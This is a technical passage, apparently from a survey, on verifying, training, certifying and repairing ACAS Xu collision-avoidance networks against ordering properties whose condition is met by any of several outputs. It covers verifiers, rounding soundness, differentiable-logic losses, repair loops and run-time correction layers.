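Much of this success depends on the network having only five inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes, and doing it four times gives about a million. This is manageable because many boxes never need the full subdivision and a graphics card can process large batches at once. After four halvings, each box is a sixteenth as wide as the original along each input. Fewer ReLUs can switch inside such a small box, so the network is closer to linear there, and one turn is more likely to outrank COC throughout the box.

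A network that classifies CIFAR-100 photographs has 3,072 inputs. Halving every input's range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Halving only one range leaves the other 3,071 as wide as before and barely tightens the bounds. PyRAT's developers therefore branch on inputs for small networks and on ReLUs for larger ones.

Two other benchmarks in the competition suggest that the number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. One uses networks that generate a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance and then estimate the distance from the picture. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 queries. The CIFAR-100 networks have only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved just 129 of 200 queries. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple bounding method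 could already verify.

Most image queries concern a fixed label, so the witness does not change. An exception is a benchmark based on YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects in a picture. The property holds if, after every allowed small change to the image, *at least one* box still identifies the object, and that box may differ from one change to another. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 queries, so disjunctive properties can be proved for some image networks. But the image has 8,112 inputs, too many for a verifier to rely on dividing the input region into small pieces. Joint constraints and weighted averages become more important here because they can handle a changing witness without such division.

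### Rounding in the deployed network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a property proved for exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds every intermediate result, even if the verifier handles its own rounding errors perfectly.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of operations as well as the precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1 exactly. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1, and 64-bit arithmetic gives 1 in either order. A neuron that computes such a sum can therefore give different outputs depending on how the computer runs the network.

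Szász and colleagues built neurons of this kind into a network that reads handwritten digits, making it give wrong answers in some environments. On a graphics card, one version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. They tested ten verifier configurations, including three of β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest version but missed both the version that reacts to precision and the hardest version that reacts to order. Verifying with exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the network behaves correctly when computed exactly.

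These networks were sabotaged, and none was an ACAS Xu network. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes a score very slightly, which matters only when two scores are nearly tied. This milder problem arose in the competition, where Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once allowing an error of one millionth. On CIFAR-100, NNV received credit for 190 proofs under the strict rule, but 19 of those counted as errors under the tolerant rule. The ACAS Xu results were identical under both rules.

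Some wrong proofs have causes other than rounding in the deployed network. In another benchmark, all 50 queries had a hidden counterexample, but NeuralSAT wrongly returned UNSAT on 12 of them and CORA on 18. Both tools did very well on ACAS Xu. For the ACAS Xu properties that hold, agreement among several independently built tools is better evidence than any single verdict.

Engineers can guard against ordinary rounding by proving a slightly stronger property. Suppose they know that each deployed score differs from the exact one by at most d. The difference between two scores is then off by at most 2d. "COC is not best" therefore holds for the deployed network if, at every input, some turn beats COC by more than 2d in exact arithmetic. In the query, each comparison y0 ≤ y_j becomes y0 ≤ y_j + 2d.

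Finding d is the difficult part. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through every step, gives correct bounds if it uses the same precision and order of operations as the deployed network. Matching them is realistic for a flight computer that always runs the same instructions in the same order, but much less so for a graphics card, where the order can change from one run to the next.

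## Why attacks, training and certificates built for labels do not fit

A verifier checks a network after training. Researchers have also developed quicker ways to search for violations, training methods that reduce them, and certificates fast enough to compute with every output. Most of this work began with image classifiers and local robustness, so its methods are designed around keeping a label constant. They fail on ordering properties if applied unchanged, but many of their parts, such as gradient search and the propagation of bounds through a network, still work.

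### What the methods assume

A typical robustness method makes four assumptions:

1. The region has a data point at its centre.
2. The region is a small ball around that point, with the same radius for every input.
3. One label is correct throughout the region.
4. Training should favour that label over all the others.

φ2, φ3 and φ8 break the first two through their preconditions. These describe situations, without reference to any recorded example, and the resulting boxes have very unequal sides. The table gives the width of each box as a share of the input's full range.

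| | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ2 | 7.9% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| φ3 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 20% | 20% |
| φ8 | 100% | 12.5% | 3.2% | 55% | 50% |

On this scale, the largest cube that fits inside φ3's box has sides of 0.5%. Covering the box takes about 13,000 such cubes, and a robustness method needs a labelled point at the centre of each. Ordinary training data will not include these points, because points spread evenly over the input ranges almost always fall outside such a small box.

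The third assumption fails because φ3 permits four winners, φ8 permits two and φ2 permits all five. The fourth assumption also fails, because it requires a single correct label to favour.

Using a label-based method anyway requires choosing a stand-in label. The network's own label is the worst choice, because wherever the network violates φ3 that label is COC, and the method would treat the error as correct. Picking one turn for the whole box requires just one of the several turns that φ3 accepts, and penalises sensible turns in the other direction. For φ8, picking weak left would penalise a network for ending its turn, which the property allows.

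The lookup table is a better source of labels because its advice can vary across the box. But the table isn't public, and a ball that crosses the border where the table's advice changes between left and right still gets only one label.

A paraphrase can also introduce a stand-in label. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduces its training method with a property that appears to be φ2, but describes it as a rule that the network should advise COC when the intruder is distant and much slower. This fixed-label rule is much stricter than φ2. The paper's formal definition of a property allows "or", so the wording may not have affected the experiments.

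### Three losses for the same output

Training reduces a number called the loss. The gradient is how fast the loss changes with each score. Gradient descent adjusts the weights so that scores with a positive gradient tend to fall and those with a negative gradient tend to rise.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With the lowest score as best, it first turns the scores into probabilities,

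p_k = exp(−y_k) / (exp(−y0) + … + exp(−y4))

and the loss for label k is −log p_k. It gets smaller as label k gains on every other label.

φ3 needs a loss that is positive only while COC outranks all four turns:

max(0, min(y1, y2, y3, y4) − y0)

This is the gap between COC and the closest turn, or zero if some turn outranks COC. The other properties can be handled the same way. For φ2 the expression is max(0, y0 − max(y1, y2, y3, y4)), and for φ8 it is max(0, min(y0, y1) − min(y2, y3, y4)).

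Another option for φ3 is to multiply the four score gaps between COC and the turns, counting a gap as zero if the turn outranks COC. The product is then zero whenever at least one turn ties with or outranks COC.

Suppose the scores are COC 0.2, weak left 0.5, weak right 0.6, strong left 0.4 and strong right 0.9. COC is best, so φ3 fails. The closest turn is strong left, and the closest-gap loss is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The product loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0168. Cross-entropy with strong left as the stand-in label is 1.52. The three losses have these gradients:

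| Output | Score | Cross-entropy (strong left) | Closest gap | Product of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COC | 0.2 | −0.268 | −1 | −0.206 |
| weak left | 0.5 | −0.199 | 0 | 0.056 |
| weak right | 0.6 | −0.180 | 0 | 0.042 |
| strong left | 0.4 | 0.780 | 1 | 0.084 |
| strong right | 0.9 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.024 |

All three losses raise COC's score and lower that of strong left. Cross-entropy also raises the scores of the other three turns, which makes them worse, although φ3 permits any of them to win. It can also increase when the outputs improve. If weak left's score drops to 0.1 and nothing else changes, φ3 holds and the other two losses fall to zero, but cross-entropy rises from 1.52 to 1.61.

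The closest-gap loss adjusts the score of only one turn at each input, the closest one. That turn may be strong left at one input and weak right at another, so the loss doesn't commit the network to a single turn.

Training with the product changes the scores of all four turns, most strongly the one with the smallest gap. However, the size of its gradient depends heavily on the scale of the scores. If all four gaps are 0.01, the gradient for each turn is one millionth, so training almost stalls just before the property holds. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes this gradient a million times larger, while the gradient of the closest-gap loss stays the same. This matters for ACAS Xu, where the scores stand for penalties and φ1 sets its limit at 1500. Anyone using the product would have to rescale the scores first and choose the step size carefully.

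### The rules for "and" and "or" in DL2

The product is not specific to φ3. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, use it for every "or" in a system that turns logical conditions into losses. Their main rules are:

- a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B
- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B

No loss is negative, so a sum is zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if at least one part is. The whole loss is therefore zero exactly when the condition holds. For a strict comparison, DL2 adds a fixed penalty at a tie. This keeps the logic exact but does not help training, because a fixed penalty has no gradient.

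One of Fischer and colleagues' own examples is a disjunction. CIFAR-100 has no class for "people", but it has classes such as baby, boy and woman. The constraint requires the total probability of these classes to be either very small or very large. The loss penalizes only totals in between, so the network can classify a picture as showing a person or as not showing one.

A table in the framework paper by Flinkow and colleagues appears to swap the two rules, using the product for "and" and the sum for "or". With the rules swapped, the φ3 loss in the example would be 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.7 = 1.6, and it would reach zero only when no turn scores worse than COC. Training would then push COC to last place. For φ2, the swapped rule would require COC to be best. The original DL2 paper states the rules clearly, and *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives the same ones,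 so the table is almost certainly a mistake.

The framework paper's worked example for φ2 contains a second error. It uses 60 feet per second as the intruder's minimum speed, although φ2 sets it as the maximum. The resulting box contains nearly every intruder that φ2 excludes. Encoding errors like those in verifier queries can evidently affect training too, and training produces no counterexample that would expose them.

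DL2 is one of several differentiable logics, which translate logical formulas into losses. Some come from fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true, and use the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) defines a common language for these systems so that researchers can compare them.

No loss is best in every respect. Flinkow and colleagues cite proofs that no differentiable logic has every desirable property, such as being smooth and responding to progress on any part of an "and". The gradients above show a similar trade-off for "or", since the closest-gap loss leaves out three of the turns and the product works badly after a change of scale. Fischer and colleagues cite work that compared standard translations and found multiplication best suited to gradient descent, so the closest-gap loss isn't necessarily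 better in practice.

### Searching for a counterexample

A gradient attack starts at a data point and computes how the loss changes with each input. It takes a small step that increases the loss of the correct label, moves back to the edge of the ball if the step went outside, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the label changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many.

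That last criterion is wrong for φ3. An attack that starts from an input where the network advises weak left will report an input where the network advises weak right, even though that advice does not violate φ3.

Gradient attacks are easy to adapt and need the least change of all the methods built for labels. The attack can start anywhere in the precondition's box and move back into that box instead of a ball. Targeted attacks already look for a particular label, so a targeted attack on COC searches for violations of φ3, and φ8 needs three such attacks, one for each forbidden advisory. Violations of φ2 have COC in last place. Multiplying all five scores by −1 turns last place into first, and the same attack on COC then works.

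A less obvious difficulty is that the property's loss is zero at every safe input. Its gradient is zero there as well, so an attack that starts from a safe input has no direction to follow. Fischer and colleagues avoid this by using two losses. The search minimises the loss of the *negated* property, which for φ3 is

max(0, y0 − y1) + max(0, y0 − y2) + max(0, y0 − y3) + max(0, y0 − y4)

This sum is positive wherever some turn outranks COC, and it shrinks to zero as COC becomes best. Training then uses the property's own loss at the input the search found.

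They also keep the input limits out of the loss. If one term measures how far an input lies outside the box and another compares scores, the two can differ greatly in size, and the search tends to reduce one but not the other. Moving each input back to the nearest point in the box avoids this problem, and the same method works for balls and other convex sets where the nearest point is easy to compute.

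A search for violations doesn't need gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) samples inputs and uses the property to choose where to sample next. On N_2,1 it found a violation of φ2 in all 100 runs, taking about 0.07 seconds and 318 samples. On N_1,6 it succeeded in 96 of 100 runs, taking about 19 seconds and 70,000 samples. Reluplex had averaged 39 minutes on the networks that violate φ2. Like simulation, the search cannot prove that there are no violations.

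*Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) argues generally for this kind of search. It proposes that attacks should aim to break a stated rule about what indicates a class, rather than to change the predicted class, and shows that the standard attack is a special case. It is a position paper about rules based on recognisable concepts, so it supports the definition more than it shows results.

### Training on the worst input

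Adversarial training runs an attack during training. For each training example, it searches the surrounding ball for the input with the highest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. The standard version needs a ball and a correct label, so it has the same faults as the attack. A bad stand-in label also does more damage here, because it changes the network. If strong left is the label for φ3's whole box, the search looks for inputs where the network turns right, and training adjusts the network so that it no longer turns right there.

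Flinkow and colleagues keep the loop but change both parts. Their training minimises, on average over the data,

λ × (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) × (highest property loss in the precondition's region)

The prediction loss uses labelled examples, while the property loss needs no label. One translation step turns the precondition into boxes, with "or" as a union and "and" as an intersection. Another turns the postcondition into a loss, using whichever differentiable logic the user picks. An existing algorithm adjusts λ, the balance between the two losses, during training, so the user doesn't have to tune it by hand. As written, the search maximises the property loss, which with DL2 is flat wherever the property holds. The software uses an improved form of PGD and many random starting points, which helps if some of them land where the loss is not flat.

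The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so the experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a controller for a small gliding drone. On MNIST, the requirement was that the outputs barely change when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. Ordinary training gave 99.3% accuracy, but under attack the network met the requirement for only 0.5% of images. Training with DL2 gave 97.0% accuracy, and the network met the requirement for 92.4% of images under attack. Training with a fuzzy logic did about as well under attack, but accuracy fell to 86.3%.

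The drone controller has six inputs and one output, which shifts the drone's centre of mass. The table gives the share of attacked samples that still satisfied each rule.

| Rule | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the planned path | 34% | 98% | 98% |
| Moderate output when near the path at a suitable angle | 0% | 95% | 83–86% |
| Pitch up when close above the path and diving fast | 0% | 95% | 92% |
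| No abrupt change of output near the path | 0% | 72% | 94% |

The gains are large, but the controller's typical error rose from 3% of the output range to between 5.5% and 18%, depending on the rule and the logic. The test also seems small. Every percentage reported for the drone is a whole multiple of 1/64, which suggests 64 samples.

The second rule shows that the software uses DL2's original rules. It requires the output to be at least 0.184 *and* at most 0.19. Every number meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of their two losses is always zero. If the software translated "and" as a product, the total loss would also always be zero, and training could not have raised the figure from 0% to 95%.

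None of these rules tests a disjunction between outputs, because the drone's network has only one output and the MNIST requirement is a single comparison. Flinkow and colleagues translate φ2 into their framework but don't train with it. Their experiments therefore support the use of boxes and logical losses in general, but only the mathematics supports the claim that the framework handles properties like φ3. They also state that such methods give almost no formal guarantee, since a low loss at the inputs a search found proves nothing about other inputs.

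### Training on bounds

Certified training avoids that weakness by using bounds instead of single inputs. It propagates the whole ball through the network to compute a lower bound l_k and an upper bound u_k on every score. It then applies cross-entropy to a worst-case output, in which the correct label gets its upper bound and every other label gets its lower bound. If the correct label is still best in this output, it is best throughout the ball.

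The step that fails is the construction of the worst case, which needs a correct label. For φ3 the worst case is different. COC gets its lowest score and every turn gets its highest, and the loss is

max(0, min(u1, u2, u3, u4) − l0)

The loss can still reach zero only if a single witness works for the whole region, so Lin and colleagues split the region into smaller pieces during training, much as a verifier does.

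Their method, ART, measures how far an output is from satisfying the property. For "or" it takes the smaller of two distances, and for "and" the larger. With ordinary straight-line distance, its loss for φ3 at a single output is the closest gap divided by √2. For a piece of the input region, it takes the largest distance among all the outputs that the bounds allow. Each round then has these steps:

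1. Add up the losses of all the pieces. If the sum is zero and accuracy is good enough, stop.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the property loss and the ordinary accuracy loss together.
3. Take the pieces with the highest losses and cut each in half, along the input that seems to contribute most to the loss.

A zero loss proves the property on every piece and so on the whole region. Part of the initial loss comes from loose bounds, which include outputs that the network can't produce. In a small example with two inputs, the loss is about 8.4 for the whole region. After one cut along each input, the highest loss of any piece is about 6.5. After 11 rounds, with 76 pieces, the loss reaches zero.

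Lin and colleagues ran ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. They had no access to the original training data, so they drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points evenly from the input ranges and labelled them with the existing networks. ART proved the required properties on all 36 networks that had violations and on all nine that had none. Without the cuts, it proved them on 34 of the 36 and eight of the nine. The cuts also raised the repaired networks' average agreement with the existing ones on test points from 94.5% to 96.1%, and increased training time from 58 to 69 seconds per network.

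These results are the best evidence here that label-free training works on disjunctive properties. The accuracy figures measure agreement with networks that were themselves faulty, so they are less informative than they look. Uniformly sampled points will also almost never fall in φ3's box, so the figures can't show whether ART's networks choose sensible turns there.

Lin and colleagues also tried training eight of the networks on single points. One version used 5,000 points drawn from the properties' regions, and another used counterexamples from a verifier. Both failed to enforce the properties in most cases, and some of the networks lost a lot of accuracy. Lin and colleagues were comparing these versions with their own method, ART, and they stopped the counterexample version after 20 passes over the data because it was no longer improving. Still, the results suggest that replacing the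 label and the ball in adversarial training may not be enough to produce a network that passes verification.

ART's guarantee depends on the loss reaching zero, which may not happen. Leino and colleagues object to provably safe training for this reason. For example, the original network for predicting collisions between two vehicles satisfied 328 of its 500 robustness properties. ART raised this number to 481 but could not raise it further, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 96.8%. The proofs for those 481 properties are still valid, but the other 19 have no guarantee.

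### Certificates from limits on change

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If K_ij is such a constant for the difference between scores i and j, that difference changes by at most ε × K_ij within a distance ε of the current input. To certify label k, a method checks that

y_j − y_k > ε × K_jk for every j ≠ k

The check is fast, because it needs only the current scores and constants that someone has computed in advance.

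For φ3 the check demands too much. It is enough that

y0 − y_j > ε × K_0j for at least one turn j

To prove φ3 this way, someone would have to cover the entire box with balls, each with its own witness. A common estimate of the constants multiplies together the limits for each layer, so it can be far too high for a network with several layers. The balls must then be very small, and covering the box takes a lot of computation.

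Leino and Fredrikson build a more general repair into the network. It is based on affinity robustness, which lets the top labels swap places within a permitted group. For each possible number of top labels, the certificate checks whether every label in the top set outscores every label outside it by more than the allowed change. If no permitted set passes, the network returns "reject" instead of a label.

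Relaxing the requirement in this way helps on images. A network certified for a constant label rejected 39% of satellite pictures labelled "highway". Another network, whose certificate could cover up to three labels, certified 72% of those rejected pictures. Many of them showed scenes with more than one reasonable label, such as a road through farmland, which could be "highway" or "annual crop".

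For ACAS Xu, Leino and Fredrikson drew random inputs and labelled them with a public network. They trained a new network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and set ε to 0.01, half the smallest distance they estimated between two inputs with different labels. The permitted groups were pairs of neighbouring advisories, such as strong left and weak left, or weak left and COC. The network rejected 19.5% of inputs and gave the correct advisory with a certificate for 74.9%. Its accuracy without the certificate was 85.8%.

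Checking a point this way takes one run of the network, and a whole batch takes milliseconds. Gopinath and colleagues needed an average of 7.6 hours for each point they certified, and their checks timed out on 16% of points. The comparison favours the newer method because it used a network trained to be easy to certify, while the older method had to work with a network as it was. Leino and Fredrikson acknowledge that the published measurements are not directly comparable.

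These certificates don't prove φ3 because weak left and COC form a permitted pair, so the advice may switch to COC inside a certified ball. A certificate for a group of the four turns would rule out that switch.

### Certificates from a vote

Randomized smoothing replaces a network's answer with a vote. It runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If that label leads by enough, the vote returns the same label for every input within a certain distance of the original.

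This method fails on φ3 when permitted turns split the vote. Suppose weak left and weak right each get 45% of the votes and COC gets 10%. No label leads, so the method certifies nothing, although COC is far from winning. Counting only the votes for COC fixes this. If COC has less than a fifth of the votes, at least one of the four turns must have more than a fifth, so COC cannot win. With normally distributed noise, a COC share of 10% stays below a fifth as long as the input moves by less than 0.44 standard deviations of the noise.

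A version by Jia and colleagues certifies that a chosen class stays among the k most popular classes. Leino and Fredrikson object that for an unlabelled picture nobody knows which class to choose. That objection doesn't apply to φ2, because the property specifies COC. Its requirement that COC is not the worst of the five outputs is the same as requiring COC to be among the best four.

But the votes can rank the advisories differently from the scores. COC could score well and come second on every sample, yet receive no votes. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so the aircraft would have to run the vote in flight. According to Leino and Fredrikson, the certificate takes hundreds of thousands of samples to be conclusive, and it holds only with high probability. Even after the repair, smoothing seems a poor choice for networks that must give advice every second and that engineers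 made small enough to fit old avionics.

### Turning the property into a label

Another approach keeps the label-based tools and changes the problem. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) adds a few layers to the end of the network that classify its scores as a violation or not. The property then becomes an ordinary robustness property of the longer network, which must return the label "no violation" throughout the region. According to DNNV's *Property Reduction* documentation, every problem then has the same form, namely that the first output is the winning class for all inputs.

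The extra layers now contain the disjunction. When the original network switches from a left turn to a right turn, the longer network keeps returning "no violation", so a tool that looks for label changes no longer raises a false alarm. Rescaling each input so that its limits are −1 and 1 also turns a box into a ball. The region then has a centre, a single radius and one correct label. It may still be large, so a tool with loose bounds will have to divide it.

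Shriver and colleagues illustrate the method with a rule for pictures of clothing. If the network classifies a picture as a coat, "pullover" must score at least as well as "sneaker". MIPVerify, one of the 13 verifiers that DNNV supports, accepts only robustness properties, so it could not handle this rule directly. With DNNV's translations, the verifiers could run 74% of existing benchmarks, up from 30%. Those translations also include simplifying networks and converting file formats, so the reduction accounts for only part of the gain.

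*Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, proposes using the same step to apply attacks to general properties. Their tool, DNNF, treats each attack as a search for violations of a robustness property. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses DNNF. It trains a network to imitate a physical system and translates a requirement on the system's behaviour into robustness problems for that network. FGSM, PGD and two other standard attacks can then search for violations.

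How well an attack works after the reduction depends on what the extra layers compute. If they output a constant wherever the property holds, the attack again has no gradient to follow. Layers that compute the margin g without cutting it off at zero give the attack a gradient to follow even when it starts from a safe input.

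## Repairing a network or correcting its output

When a verifier returns a counterexample, an engineer can repair the network by changing its trained weights until the property holds, or leave the weights alone and add a step after the network that checks each output and reorders the scores if they break a rule. Repair happens once, before deployment, and must end with a proof, while correction requires no proof about the network but has to run every time the network is used.

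### The repair loop

The network to repair usually works well apart from its violations, so the aim is to remove them without spoiling the rest. Boetius and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to g(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the precondition

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, and J measures how badly the network does its ordinary task. As in the section on queries, g is a single number that is negative where the output violates the property. For φ2 it is max(y1, y2, y3, y4) − y0. The hard part is "for every x", which imposes infinitely many conditions. Counterexample-guided repair replaces them with a short list that grows. In SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, the loop runs as follows:

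1. Search the precondition's box for the input with the lowest g. An off-the-shelf global optimiser does this, treating the network as a black box.
2. If g is negative there, add a penalty of μ × max(0, −g) for that input to the training loss, with μ = 1.
3. Retrain. If the input still violates the property, double μ and retrain again.
4. Return to step 1. Once the search finds nothing, run a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the search missed, go back to step 2, and if it returns UNSAT, stop.

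If the network's scores are 900 for COC, 100 for weak left, 700 for weak right, 860 for strong left and 500 for strong right, g is 860 − 900 = −40. The penalty therefore starts at 40 and grows to 80 and then 160 if retraining doesn't remove the violation. The ordinary training loss stays in the sum throughout, which tends to limit changes to the network's other answers. The slow verifier typically runs only once.

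Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair and three other tools on 36 cases, giving each tool three hours per case. In 33 cases, the network violated φ2. In another, N_1,9 violated φ7, and in another, N_2,9 violated φ8. The last case required N_2,9 to satisfy five properties together. "Agreement" below means the share of sampled inputs on which the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original.

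| Tool | Proved repairs | Median agreement | Median change in scores | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | timeout |

nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network. It is fast and succeeds slightly more often, but it preserves only the label and lets the scores drift. That would be harmful in a system that adds up scores over several possible positions of the intruder. DL2's poor result probably comes from its implementation, which has a cross-entropy loss built in, so it says little about logical losses in general.

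All 28 of SpecRepair's successes were on φ2. None of the tools produced a proved repair for φ7, φ8 or the combined case, although Katz and colleagues accepted the violation of φ8 as a real fault. ART, which trains on bounds, did prove the required properties on every network, so these cases can be solved.

A proved repair can also be a bad one, because the proof covers only the property being repaired. SpecRepair's version of N_2,7 satisfies φ2 but gives the same advisory as the original on only 14.5% of inputs. The repair changed the scores by just 0.15 on average, so the best two must be close enough over most of the input range for a tiny shift to swap them.

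### Whether the loop ends

Each round removes the known counterexamples, but retraining can create new ones elsewhere. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop must eventually stop for models that are linear in the input, with linear specifications. The worst violation then lies at a corner of the input box, and no corner can be a counterexample twice, because retraining has to satisfy the specification at every counterexample already found. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop needs at most 32 counterexamples. A similar argument covers a single ReLU neuron.

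The proof does not extend to comparisons joined by "or", even for a linear model. In the earlier example with scores of 0 for COC, x − 0.2 for left and −x − 0.2 for right, g equals 0.2 + |x|. Its lowest value is at x = 0, in the middle of the interval, so checking the corners is not enough. A fixed-label property avoids this problem because each of its comparisons can be treated as a separate linear property.

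For whole networks, the repair loop can run forever if the input set is unbounded, while the weights and the counterexamples grow without limit. For bounded input sets, which include those of all the ACAS Xu properties, it is not known whether the loop always terminates.

Whether the repair loop ends can also depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns. For example, suppose a model with one weight θ outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1. The output must be at least zero and θ should be as close to zero as possible, so the correct value is θ = 1. A verifier that always returns the worst violation gives x = 1 first, and one repair is enough. A verifier that stops at the first violation it finds may return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest input, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

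This turned out not to matter in practice. Boetius and colleagues ran the loop on the 34 networks that violate φ2, again with a limit of three hours:

| Source of counterexamples | Repaired | Median agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, worst violation | 28 | 99.6% |
| Verifier, first violation found | 34 | 99.5% |
| Fast global search, then verifier | 34 | 99.6% |

The worst violations usually led to fewer rounds, but finding them took so long that the method was slower overall and timed out on six networks. None of the failures showed the very long runs of repairs that an endless loop would produce. A gradient attack, also tried as the fast search, generally failed to find any counterexamples on these networks. This is surprising, since guided sampling needs only a few hundred inputs to find one on N_2,1, and it suggests that an attack adapted to an ordering property may not work well.

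The agreement figures come from a grid of more than 24 million inputs per network, excluding the counterexamples. A median agreement of 99.6% therefore means the advisory changed at about 100,000 grid points. Agreement for N_2,7 again fell to 14.5% with the fast search but stayed at 99.5% when the verifier supplied the first violation it found, so the drop depends on which counterexamples the loop uses.

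These repairs enforce only φ2. The original networks provably satisfy φ3 and φ4, but those proofs do not apply to the new weights, so anyone using a repaired network would first have to verify both properties again.

### Patches for single regions

Retraining can change the network's answer anywhere. Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this inside the regions they repair by leaving the original network N as it is and training a small extra network, or patch, for each one. For an input x in at least one of those regions, the output becomes

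F(x) = N(x) + the sum of P_j(x) over every region j that contains x

A verifier computes upper bounds on how far each wrong label can outscore the right one in the region, and training adjusts only the patch to push those bounds below zero. Once all the bounds are negative, the property is proved for that region. If training stalls, the method cuts the region in half, much as ART does. A heuristic also chooses patches for inputs outside every region, to try to make the network more robust there, but without a guarantee.

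Chi and colleagues designed the method for local robustness and report proved repairs in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets. Their loss needs one correct label per region, so it doesn't fit φ3 unchanged. The change needed looks small, because the region can be φ3's own box and a bound on g can replace the bounds on the separate labels.

Unlike patches, some repair methods enforce a constraint at the corners of an input region. The number of corners doubles with each additional input, so these methods are impractical for images but not for a network with five inputs. Ordering properties raise another difficulty. Safe corners guarantee that the whole region is safe only if the network is linear there and the set of safe outputs is convex. That set is generally not convex for a disjunctive property, which holds when at least one of several conditions is met.

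### Reordering the scores at run time

Leino and colleagues add a "self-correcting layer" after the network. They argue that merely raising an alarm would not be enough, because an unmanned aircraft cannot abort the computation in the middle of an encounter. The layer receives the input and the scores, and works as follows:

1. Find the rules whose preconditions the input satisfies. If the scores satisfy all their postconditions, return the scores unchanged.
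2. Otherwise, join those postconditions with "and" and rewrite the result in disjunctive normal form. Satisfying any one group is then enough.
3. Move to the front of the list every group that lets the current best advisory stay best, meaning that no comparison in the group ranks another advisory above it.
4. Go through the list and take the first group without a contradiction. To test a group, draw an arrow from i to j for every comparison y_i < y_j. The group is contradictory exactly when the arrows form a cycle, such as COC before weak left, weak left before strong left, and strong left before COC. If every group has a cycle, return a symbol that means "no answer".
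5. List the advisories in an order that respects the arrows, which is called a topological sort. Put the current best advisory first if no arrow points to it.
6. Give the lowest score to the first advisory on the list, the next lowest to the second, and so on.

The last step uses the same five numbers as before, because the rules concern only their order.

Take the scores above, at an input that φ2 covers. COC is worst, so the rule fails. The postcondition has four groups of one comparison each: y0 < y1, y0 < y2, y0 < y3 and y0 < y4. The group y0 < y1 would put COC ahead of weak left, the current best, so it goes to the back. The layer takes y0 < y2, which puts COC ahead of weak right. One order that respects this is weak left, strong right, COC, weak right, strong left. Handing out the scores from lowest to highest gives the second row of this table:

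| | COC | weak left | weak right | strong left | strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 900 | 100 | 700 | 860 | 500 |
| Worked example | 700 | 100 | 860 | 900 | 500 |
| Appendix procedure | 860 | 100 | 900 | 700 | 500 |
| Smallest change | 860 | 100 | 700 | 900 | 500 |

The second row is the worked example from Leino and colleagues, converted so that the lowest score is best. It is based on one of several valid orders. Applying the sorting procedure in their appendix to the same scores gives the third row, where weak right falls from third place to last. Both rows satisfy φ2 and keep weak left best, but neither makes the smallest possible change, which is to swap COC with strong left.

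The score for weak right changes only because its comparison comes early in the list. This doesn't affect an aircraft that follows the best advisory. But in a system that adds up scores over possible positions, weak right now has a higher expected penalty for a reason unrelated to the encounter.

### What the layer guarantees

Leino and colleagues prove that the layer's output satisfies all the rules unless they contradict each other at that input, which is the only case in which the layer returns "no answer". They also prove that the layer keeps the network's best advisory whenever the rules allow it to be best, a property they call transparency.

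An accuracy-preservation theorem addresses the worry that correction might damage a good network. It assumes that, at every input, some output satisfies the rules and ranks the correct advisory best. Under this assumption, the corrected network gives the correct advisory wherever the original network did, because the rules permit that advisory and, by transparency, the correction keeps it.

Someone has to check the premise for each rule. φ2 always meets it, because φ2 only requires that COC not be worst, so any advisory can still be best. φ3 meets it only if COC is never the correct advice in the head-on box, which may well be false for the three networks that φ3 leaves out. Applying φ3 to them could replace correct COC advice with needless turns, because the layer enforces the rules even when this makes the advice less accurate.

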